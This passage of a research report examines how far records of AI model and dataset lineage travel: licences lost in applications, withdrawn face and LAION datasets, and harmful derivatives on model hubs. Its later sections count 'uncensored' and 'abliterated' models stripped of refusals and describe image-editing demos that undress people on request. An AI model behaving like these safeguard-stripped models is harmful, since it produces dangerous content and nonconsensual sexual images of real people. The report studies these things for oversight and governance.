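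These percentages come from small groups. A share of 27.9% is impossible with 50 respondents but matches 12 out of 43, so some producers probably skipped the question. Even in a perfectly random sample, 12 out of 43 would be consistent with a true share of about 17% to 43%. This sample was not perfectly random, since only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers took part, and the researchers deliberately added people who had been active recently. The survey is good evidence that tracing several generations back is uncommon, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

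The obstacles are similar to those found in studies of the hub. Among producers, 54% said that the information was scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers, compared with 42% of consumers. Among consumers, 45% said that creators had not documented the base model, compared with 40% of producers. Over a third of producers also had trouble telling apart several overlapping adaptations of the same model.

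Most people who check a base model rely on the same records they criticise as incomplete. Among producers, 60% used tags, cards and similar information on the platform, 56% used academic papers and 48% considered the reputation of the organisation behind the model. Only 24% audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Consumers used every method less often, and 15% did any audit or inspection. Tests that infer lineage from weights therefore have few users so far, at least among respondents.

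Producers' reasons for incomplete documentation suggest that much of it could be fixed. The main reason was time pressure, which 64% said always or often got in the way. Only 10% said the same about the base model's details being proprietary. Software that recorded the parent model during training would greatly help producers who are short of time. However, people with something to hide are unlikely to answer a survey about documentation, so these answers are less representative of dishonest uploaders than of forgetful ones.

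Ajibode and colleagues also argue that producers put information where consumers do not look. 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README file, while the largest group of consumers, 38%, expected them in the model card. Some of this mismatch may only be a difference in terms, because on Hugging Face the README file is the model card. The mismatch over training settings is stronger evidence. Two thirds of producers described these settings in the README, but 42% of consumers looked for them in a configuration file, where a program could read them.

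Producers favoured naming rules, version numbers and a visual lineage graph, while consumers favoured a compulsory card template and a rule requiring developers to disclose the models they built on. Neither group was enthusiastic about bills of materials: 60% of producers expected resistance to compulsory use of SPDX's AI profile, and none proposed AIBOM generators as an improvement. One producer compared tracking every data source and library to counting grains of sand on a beach. A consumer doubted that the tools could produce accurate records when they "can't actually see inside the model".

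The survey also covered the freelancer's situation, in which someone discovers a flaw in a model that others have built on. Both groups relied more on testing how their own models or applications behaved than on checking a list of dependencies. Testing makes sense for someone who already suspects a problem, but Quill's maker would have no reason to test for leaked bank details until a warning arrived.

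## Do records survive the move into applications?

Researchers have looked for applications that contain hub models by searching public code for the models' names, and have found more than 100,000 software projects that load them. These projects still name the model but usually omit its licence, including any ban on harmful uses.

### Searching code for model names

A program that uses a hub model often contains a line like this:

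```
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("freelancer/Heron-Letters")
```

When the program runs, this function fetches the model from the hub. It needs the model's name to do so, which makes the line a record of the link. *PeaTMOSS* (2024), a dataset that connects models to public software, introduced a search method that later studies have adapted:

1. The researchers list the functions that load models and the libraries they belong to. For PeaTMOSS, they found 474 such functions in 27 Python libraries.
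2. They search GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, for files that import one of these libraries and call one of its functions.
3. A program converts each file into a syntax tree, a structured version of the code without comments, and confirms that the call is there.
4. The program reads the model's name from the call and looks for it on the hub.

Step 3 is necessary because a plain text search produces many false matches. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) checked 383 matching files by hand and rejected 73 (19%). In some of the rejected files, the call appeared only in a comment or a demonstration. Others belonged to someone else's package or called an unrelated function with the same name.

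Step 4 fails more often. PeaTMOSS includes 28,575 projects that load models, but the researchers could name a model for only 15,129 of them (53%). In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so for 12,180 of 28,065 (43%). The call that loads a model does not contain the model's name if the program gets it from a settings file or from its user. Banyongrakkul and colleagues recovered some of these names by following them through the program's variables.

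The search can also start from the models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched for the names of 9,112 popular models and reported finding 6,999 of them in 136,375 projects. The paper gives the same number of projects before and after its syntax check, so it is unclear how many false matches the check removed. In a later audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a similar check reduced the number of projects by 14%, from 194,674 to 167,959.

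This is a limited form of forward tracing that does not require anyone to file a bill of materials. The freelancer could search for "freelancer/Heron-Letters" and find public programs that load her model. She would not find Quill, because its code is private and it loads a copied file. The search also misses renamed models and applications that send text to a hosted service instead of loading a model.

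The researchers' own choices excluded more projects. The 2026 audit covered only Python files, and Jewitt and colleagues estimate that including notebooks, a format popular for experiments, would have added 28% more projects to the initial results. They also dropped projects that no GitHub user had starred, which left 66,819. The results therefore describe open-source developers with at least a small audience, and are weak evidence about commercial products or people who want to hide what they use.

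A match also does not show that anyone has run the model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications and found that 149 (37%) included interchangeable models. Such an application's code lists the options, but a particular user may have run only one.

### Licences as a test of what travels

Researchers have mostly measured how much information reaches applications by comparing licences. Hugging Face and GitHub both have a usual place to state the licence, and many licences require people who pass on a model to pass on its terms too. If licence information gets lost, voluntary details such as a model's known flaws probably get lost at least as often.

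The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues began with metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and grouped licences by what they require. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than credit, while machine-learning licences such as OpenRAIL and Meta's Llama licences restrict what people may do with a model. When a model had a machine-learning licence, the application using it had one too in only 0.4% of cases. Nearly all the other applications had permissive licences.

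The researchers concluded that 35.5% of the links between models and applications violated the model's licence. That figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict:

| Study | Rules for a conflict | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *PeaTMOSS* | A table for open-source licences, which left 47% of pairs unjudged | 0.24% of links |
| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | The PeaTMOSS table | 1.1% of links |
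| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | The European Union's table | 3.2% of links |
| Jewitt and colleagues (2025) | Their own table, which includes machine-learning licences | 35.5% of links |
| Wang and colleagues | Any licence more permissive than the one before it | 52% of chains |

The higher figures may overstate the legal problem. An MIT licence on an application may cover only the developer's own code. If the program downloads the model from the hub, the weights stay there under their original terms. Jewitt and colleagues count these cases as violations because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the model's terms, whatever licence the code has. The wording of each licence determines whether this requirement applies to a program that only names a model. It is more certain that applications usually omit the terms than that omitting them is illegal.

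Much of the information is already missing when a model reaches an application's developer. In an audit published in February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues covered 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Of the 4,077 models in fully permissive chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, compared with 8.1% of the applications in those chains.

Losing the text of a standard licence does little harm to tracing, since anyone can look it up. A copyright notice is more useful because it names the rights holder. The researchers found 132 models with both the licence text and a notice, and followed 2,104 links from these models to applications. In 121 cases (5.75%), the application had kept the model's notice. The researchers checked for the same wording, so they would have missed developers who gave credit in other words.

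The third study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), covers 232,270 chains. It reports that permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category of licence with stronger obligations survived in less than 7%.

The figure of 95.1% is weak evidence that licences are carried over from models to applications. In the 2025 study, 90.6% of the licences in GitHub projects were permissive. If developers had ignored the datasets' and models' licences and chosen their usual ones, about nine in ten permissive licences would still have appeared to survive. The low figures are more informative, such as the 4.2% of cases in which machine-learning licences survived between model and application.

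Counting chains also gives some models far more weight than others. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for comparison, has 21 listed training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications. It could account for as many as 34,776 chains (21 × 1,656), or 15% of the total. One research group produced all three studies with similar methods, so they are not independent confirmations.

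### How one restriction disappears

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model from the company Upstage, has a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. The open-source GitHub project ai-gradio loads the model, but Jewitt and colleagues found no recognisable licence in the project and no warning to users about the restriction.

Suppose a company builds a paid service with ai-gradio:

| Step | What the record contains |
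|---|---|
| SOLAR's page on the hub | The model's name and the ban on commercial use |
| The code of ai-gradio | The model's name |
| The paid service's dependency manifest | The name ai-gradio |

The developer of ai-gradio could easily have known about the restriction. The project's own code contained the model's name, and the model's hub page gives the licence. But the program runs whether or not anyone reads that page. Finding the restriction would be harder for the company's developers, who would have to search the code of a package they had only installed, find the name SOLAR and look it up.

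Developers do not seem to discuss this problem much. Wang and colleagues read 337 discussions about licences in GitHub projects that use hub models. Only six (1.8%) were about whether the project's licence was compatible with that of a language model. The researchers also reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of publication. Some of the other developers may have disagreed that there was a conflict, or may never have read the message.

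### A name can outlast a licence

An application can drop a model's licence and still show which model it uses. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence that restricts its use. In the July study, 321 applications that load StarCoder had a licence of their own that the researchers could classify, and 314 of these had dropped StarCoder's restrictive licence. The researchers could count these 314 only because the code still named StarCoder.

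The name survives because the program needs it to load the model, but the program still runs without the licence. The three studies include only applications that still name their models, so they cannot measure how often the name is lost too. When a firm copies a model file into its own product, as Quill's maker did, both the name and the licence may be lost.

Even when an application records a model's name, the name may be hard to find. Yasmin and colleagues report that 58.9% of the 401 applications named their models only in the source code, while 21.2% listed all their models in documentation or configuration files. A tool that compiled bills of materials from those files alone would miss most of the models.

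The name may also not identify the exact weights. Only 47 of the 401 applications (12%) specified a version of any model. If the code doesn't specify a version, the loading function requests the current one. If the freelancer replaced Heron-Letters with a corrected model under the same name, the application's code would not show which customers still had the old model.

Finally, a model's name is useful for tracing only while the model is still available. PeaTMOSS saved copies of 14,296 models, mostly in July and August 2023. By that November, 2,321 (16%) were no longer available. An application can keep running a copy it has already downloaded, but someone who looks up the name will no longer find the model's card, licence or parent.

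Applications can keep the same model for a long time. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive software releases and found that the models changed in only 406 (14%). A correct record of the model would therefore stay useful through several releases, but a flawed model could remain in the software just as long.

### What happens to restrictions on use

The licences that matter most for harmful reuse are those that prohibit particular uses. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, let people use and modify a model but ban uses such as surveillance or disinformation. Ajibode and colleagues explain that these bans generally apply to derivatives too. The bans can therefore be lost at two stages, when someone publishes a derivative under a permissive licence and when a developer builds that derivative into an application.

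Some licences contain conditions that would help with tracing. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes Meta's terms, which require anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 4 to start its name with "Llama", include a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama" in product materials. An investigator could search for those words even if the uploader had left the parent field blank, but only if the uploader had followed the terms.

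Many models have no use restrictions to lose when they move into applications. RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* and found that almost 70% had no licence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses. Another 19.2% were Qwen models, whose maker, Alibaba, has published a usage policy that neither the model cards nor the licences mention.

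A restriction can prevent harm by informing people who are willing to obey it. The developer of a hospital program might respect a ban on medical decision-making, but only if she knows about it. Failing to pass restrictions along therefore matters most for developers like her, and makes little difference to fraudsters, who would ignore the ban anyway.

A restriction can also give the model's maker grounds for legal action, but Chae and colleagues identify several obstacles. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that are only linked unless the user knew about them or had clear notice. An application that omits the terms makes notice harder to prove. The broad permissions in an Apache 2.0 licence may override a separate usage policy. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, which weakens any licence that relies on copyright.

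To enforce a licence, the maker must also discover the prohibited use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls the lack of downstream enforceability the core limitation of responsible AI licences. Suppose the licence for Heron-8B had banned impersonation and Quill had displayed that ban. Heron Labs would have a stronger case against the customer who wrote four hundred letters in a bank's name, but it would first have to find out about the letters.

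## Can the reuse of datasets be followed?

Datasets are harder to follow than models. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights, but nothing comparable passes from a dataset to a model trained on it. Each of the millions of training examples changes the weights slightly, and the finished model contains no list of those examples.

Many datasets also change before anyone trains on them. Suppose a developer takes PlainLetters, the collection of business letters in the Heron example, and removes the short letters, translates the rest into Spanish and mixes them with four other collections under the name OfficeText. The file hashes and wording no longer match those of PlainLetters, and someone who trains on OfficeText may never have heard of PlainLetters.

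Some datasets change without anyone editing them. The image collections from LAION, a German non-profit, contain web addresses and captions but no pictures, so each user has to download the images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that many addresses stop working, so nobody can fully reproduce the original collections. Two developers who report using the same collection may therefore have trained on different pictures.

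### How many models name their training data

Two of the studies already discussed give very different figures for how many models declare a training dataset. Jewitt and colleagues put it at 7.1% in their February audit, and Erfan and colleagues at 39%. The figures are compatible because they describe different groups of models:

| Group of models | Models | Models linked to a dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
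| The whole hub, August 2025 (Jewitt and colleagues) | 1,922,385 | 136,890 | 7.1% |
| Models with at least one "like", plus their ancestors (Jewitt and colleagues) | 152,246 | 39,942 | 26% |
| Models with more than 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues) | 97,940 | 38,542 | 39% |

The middle row also counts models whose ancestors declared a dataset. The models in the last row were only 3.3% of the 2.94 million in their snapshot. If 7.1% of that whole snapshot declared a dataset, the rate among the less popular models would be about 6%:

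(0.071 × 2,942,466 − 38,542) ÷ (2,942,466 − 97,940) ≈ 6.0%

A popular model's card therefore has a fair chance of naming a dataset, but a search of the hub for all models trained on PlainLetters will probably miss most of them. Parent models are documented much more often than datasets. In the February audit, 29.6% of all models named a parent.

A declared name may also be impossible to match to a dataset. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model metadata and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub.

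Even these partial records show how far a popular dataset can spread. In their July study, Jewitt and colleagues linked ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to 243 models and through them to 1,709 applications. They linked The Pile, a large text collection, to 2,139 applications. Both application totals are minimums because they cover only models whose use of the dataset was declared.

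### Tracing a dataset's own sources

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, has traced datasets by hand. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning language models. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find in its paper and on GitHub, Hugging Face and the research site Papers with Code. They looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data itself, and ignored any that covered only the accompanying code. If several licences applied, they used the strictest conditions. They also recorded who made the dataset and where its text came from.

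The audit found that hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. The annotators reduced this share to 30%, so the information often existed elsewhere. Where Hugging Face showed a licence, 66% of the analysed labels were in a different use category from the one the datasets' makers had chosen, and Hugging Face's label was often more permissive. A company could follow a label that allowed commercial use and still break the makers' terms.

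These rates describe popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023, so they may not hold for the whole hub. The annotators also relied on what makers said about their own data, and a maker can license text that belongs to someone else. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), a later audit by the same initiative, examined that problem in nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions.

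Tracing by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of the reading. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started with 83 influential datasets used to refine language models after initial training. Software agents read each dataset's page, followed links to papers, blogs and code, and extracted the names of its sources with supporting evidence. Another agent matched informal names to entries on the hub and removed impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. People reviewed the doubtful cases. The agents then repeated the process for every source they found, ending with 430 datasets and 971 links.

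The resulting graph showed overlaps that the makers had probably missed. One collection, open-instruct-v1, included both a dataset and a larger dataset that already contained it, and 46% of the collection's entries were duplicates. Another, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, from other datasets. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore score well on Omni-Math by remembering the answers.

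The agents can find only what somebody wrote down. In the general-purpose part of the graph, 68% of datasets have no known source. Some of these are original collections, but others may be poorly documented, and the graph doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Makers who withdraw a dataset need to reach everyone who still has it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied how well this worked for two datasets withdrawn in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contains photographs of faces, and DukeMTMC contains video of people on Duke University's campus.

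They first listed the datasets and models that others had made from each collection. They then used an academic search engine to find papers citing any of these, and read about a fifth of the papers to see which had used the data, since many only mentioned it. Of the 276 papers sampled for MS-Celeb-1M, 179 had used the collection or a derivative.

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. That scales up to roughly 270 and 365 uses across all the papers in the year after withdrawal. Some of the researchers probably obtained the data before 2019, so the counts do not show how many people downloaded it afterwards. The counts also leave out companies that used the data but published nothing.

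Derived datasets seem to have contributed more to reuse than copies of the originals. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two archives, while Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC. Yet the sample contained more uses of DukeMTMC than of MS-Celeb-1M, largely through derived datasets, two of which still offered its images.

Users also had little reason to stop using the withdrawn datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and DukeMTMC's web page returned an error. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset, and that makers often give no explanation. It recommends a clear notice where people used to download the data. Papers with Code posted such a notice for Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, warning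 people not to use it.

Some continued use had a good purpose. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a face-recognition competition in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) used the same version to study how being in the training data affects a system's ability to identify a person. The study was meant to inform the debate about data collection. Both would be counted as continued use in a tally of papers, so someone has to read the papers to find out which ones study the harm and which contribute to it.

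A later search suggests that use declined, but the evidence is weak. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a December 2022 search that found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with 21 in earlier work. A search of GitHub itself had found no machine-learning system using any of the withdrawn datasets. The four turned up only through Google, so a different search might have found more.

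### LAION-5B

LAION-5B contains more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, his team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view them. The team identified 1,008 links to abuse images.

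LAION took the dataset down at once. Because others already had copies, it also publicly asked them to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links. Outsiders could identify some of the dataset's users, mostly from what developers had said about their own models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data first, but readers cannot confirm such filtering from a dataset's name on a model card.

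Even when a developer is known to have used LAION-5B, it can also be unclear whether the model was trained on the harmful images. PLIP, a model that matches medical images of tissue with descriptions, used 32,000 images from the collection. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that these may have included abuse images because PLIP's developers did not filter rigorously. LAION later found 2,236 suspect links among the collection's 5.8 billion. A random sample of 32,000 would contain about 0.01 suspect images on average (32,000 × 2,236 ÷ 5.8 billion). PLIP's sample was not random, so only a list of its images could show whether it included any.

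LAION did find a way for people to correct their copies without identifying themselves. LAION (2024) describes the process:

1. In early 2023, before the discovery, LAION's researchers had calculated a hash for each original image to guard against tampering.
2. Child-protection organisations and Thiel supplied hashes of known abuse images. LAION compared the two lists without opening any links and removed the 2,236 matches. Many of those links were probably dead already.
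3. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as risky, and published the rest in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B.
4. Anyone with an old copy, or a dataset made from one, can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The suspect links are hidden among millions of others, so the comparison does not reveal them.

This is the best example of a repair that can be applied to derived datasets, as long as their owners kept the links. LAION cannot tell who has applied it. People who download Re-LAION-5B must now state their affiliation, so LAION has a list of direct users of the new version but not of the old one.

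The repair did not change models already trained on the original dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's announcement. The company Runway then removed it, days after a researcher had asked why it was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old models. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

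Removing one page did not make Stable Diffusion 1.5 unavailable. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that the model was still on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Users also put copies back on Hugging Face. One is an archival upload, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. The card of another, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, still names LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, as training data. In this case the copy kept the record of its dataset, so anyone could have found the model by searching for LAION's name, but someone still had to decide to remove it.

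Such searches may find less in future. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) says it is hard to assess how much current image generators depend on LAION, because developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data. LAION can also influence a model that was trained on none of its images. Companies have used LAION's "aesthetics predictor", a model that scores how attractive a picture is, to select images for their own private datasets, and a list of training datasets would not show this.

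### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train software that detects nudity, often for content moderation. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the collection contained nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

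The NudeNet dataset had been available through the website Academic Torrents since June 2019. The charity searched published research and found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its images or used a classifier trained on them. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Asking only who had downloaded the dataset would therefore have missed much of the reuse.

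After the charity sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from Academic Torrents. This stopped one source of new copies but did not remove existing copies. The announcement does not mention any correction to the classifier or identify any commercial products that use NudeNet. A search of academic papers would be unlikely to find such products.

NudeNet also shows that using a harmful dataset is poor evidence of harmful intent. Researchers used it to build tools that detect explicit images, and most probably did not know what it contained. A warning would have helped them, and they could be found because papers named NudeNet.

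### Testing a model for its training data

When a developer discloses nothing, an outsider can try a membership test, which is meant to detect whether a particular text or image was in a model's training data. Most such tests for language models measure whether a text is unusually predictable to the model. But it is hard to know how predictable the text would have been if it had not been in the training data. A model may assign a high probability to a routine business letter because it was trained on thousands of similar ones.

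Methods for testing whether a single text was in a model's training data have worked poorly. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several of them on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. These models are trained on most texts only once or a few times, which leaves only a faint signal for the methods to detect.

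It is easier to test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset than on a single example, because weak signals from thousands of examples add up. But the tester must compare the dataset with similar texts that the model was not trained on. If the comparison texts are newer, for example, the test may detect only the difference in date.

A dataset's makers can avoid this problem if they prepare before publication. The PlainLetters team could write 1,000 versions of an invented letter, each with a different reference number, and publish one at random. If Heron-8B was not trained on PlainLetters, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would give the published version the highest probability. Several such letters would give stronger evidence. The team would need access to the model's probabilities, and the test could miss real use if the developer filtered out the invented letters or the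 model did not memorize them. Neither this method nor the test based on training order works for a dataset published without planted text if the developer keeps the order of the training data private.

Even a reliable positive result shows only that the text reached the model. The text may have come from PlainLetters, OfficeText or a web page that both had copied, and it may have had little effect. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used for training. For 79% of them, the collection did not mention the retraction. Gracia also asked five models about serious errors in official texts that had since been corrected. Among the answers that clearly gave one version, 45% gave the wrong one. Gracia does not claim that these errors came from the datasets, and a comparison between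 a model trained on legal texts and its base model showed no effect.

In a legal dispute, how a company obtained its data may matter more than whether its model learned from it. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under a permissive licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Jewitt and colleagues recount that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A membership test could help show that a model learned from a book, but evidence of where the company got its copy would have to come from the company's own files.

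## Does lineage find harmful derivatives?

Lineage records help people find many harmful derivatives on public hubs, mostly because uploaders advertise what their models do and which models they are based on. The records help much less with models that nobody advertises. Researchers have concentrated on deepfake models, trained to depict a real person without consent, and safety-modified models, altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

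### Deepfake image models

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image generators. They found the derivatives by searching model titles on Hugging Face and the model-sharing site Civitai for "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux", without using a lineage graph. They left out rarely downloaded models and plain copies of the base models, and on Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters, which left 15,349 models.

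The researchers then classified each model by hand. They labelled a model a deepfake model if it was meant to depict an identifiable person, even if the uploader named only a character that an actor had played. They labelled a model sexual if its name advertised explicit content, even if the people shown were invented. They generated no images, so their figures reflect only what uploaders said about the models.

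| Family and site | Models | Sexual models | Their share of downloads | Deepfake models | Their share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 4.6% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 3.4% | 12.6% | 14.5% | 3.3% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 5.3% | 12% | 35% | 21% |

The download figures cover one month on Hugging Face and each model's lifetime on Civitai, so they are not directly comparable.

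Sexual models made up only 3.7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives on both sites together, but they were disproportionately popular. On Hugging Face, 44 sexual models made up 3.4% of the Flux derivatives but received 12.6% of the monthly downloads.

Deepfake models usually made up a smaller share of downloads than of models, probably because each one depicts a single person and so has a limited audience. But even one user can make any number of images of that person. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women, and not all of the women were famous. One of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

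Searching by the parent's name works well for these models partly because four fifths of the "Celebrity" models were LoRA adapters, and uploaders have to tell users which parent to load with an adapter. Uploaders can more easily hide what an adapter is for. Only 257 of about 2,080 deepfake models also met the definition of a sexual model, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders obscure a sexual purpose to stay within the sites' rules.

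Copying between sites makes tracing harder. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had moved thousands of models from Civitai to Hugging Face, some with software that uploaded them in batches. Researchers who had earlier collected Civitai's listings helped the reporter find the copies and connect them to Civitai. A parent field on Hugging Face would not have shown that connection, because it usually names another model on the hub.

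### When an ordinary model will do

Some people who want to make abusive images don't need a special derivative. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), the study behind the July 2026 news reports about deepfakes on Hugging Face, tested demo apps on the hub and the models that power them. The researchers prompted nine models from the highest-ranked image-editing demos to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so in response to a plain, one-line request.

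They also had a language model read the source code of the hub's most popular image and video demos, nearly 500 according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% had code to check the finished images or videos, and none checked users' requests.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing demos, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

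The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the demos as sexual, but it could also be too high. The demos never worked, so a user might have reworded a request several times, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would identify repeat visitors. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the requests are direct evidence of attempted misuse, and no lineage record contains such evidence.

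Testing what an app does can find this danger when its name and parent don't reveal it. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), described a prototype that automatically tests whether demos on Hugging Face can produce such images. A test like this would catch ordinary image editors that can make them, as well as derivatives made for abuse.

### Counting safety-modified models

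Many uploaders label safety-modified text models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Transformer article, reports more than 6,500 for July, but that figure covers three labels, so it can't be compared with the May figure to measure growth. In September, 8,159 models had "abliterated" in their names, according to *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026), a consultant's blog post.

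Research projects have used wider searches. Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) searched models' names, tags and cards for 18 terms and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The terms included "roleplay", which many people use for harmless fiction, and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases. Some of these repositories may therefore contain models that refuse harmful requests as often as any other model.

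To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether a model had complied in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases. The 20 models were not a random sample, because Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models and took at most one from each family. The test is good evidence that prominent models advertised as uncensored usually are, but it cannot show how many of the 8,608 had lost their safeguards.

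The largest count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. A language model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked a sample of the model's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

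Of these repositories, 3,471 were original safety-modified models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merges and datasets. The total is therefore much larger than the number of distinct models.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used lineage as well as labels in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and counted both models that had lost their safeguards and models that never had any.

| Source | Counted up to | What the source counted | Number |
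|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models that a trained program classified as lacking safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories of text models matching 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models, copies, merges and datasets linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
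| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with "abliterated" in the name | 8,159 |

The definitions differ too much for these figures to form a trend. The best evidence of growth comes from a single dataset. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original safety-modified models per month before November 2025, when a free tool made modifying them much easier, and about 338 per month afterwards.

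### A few accounts and many copies

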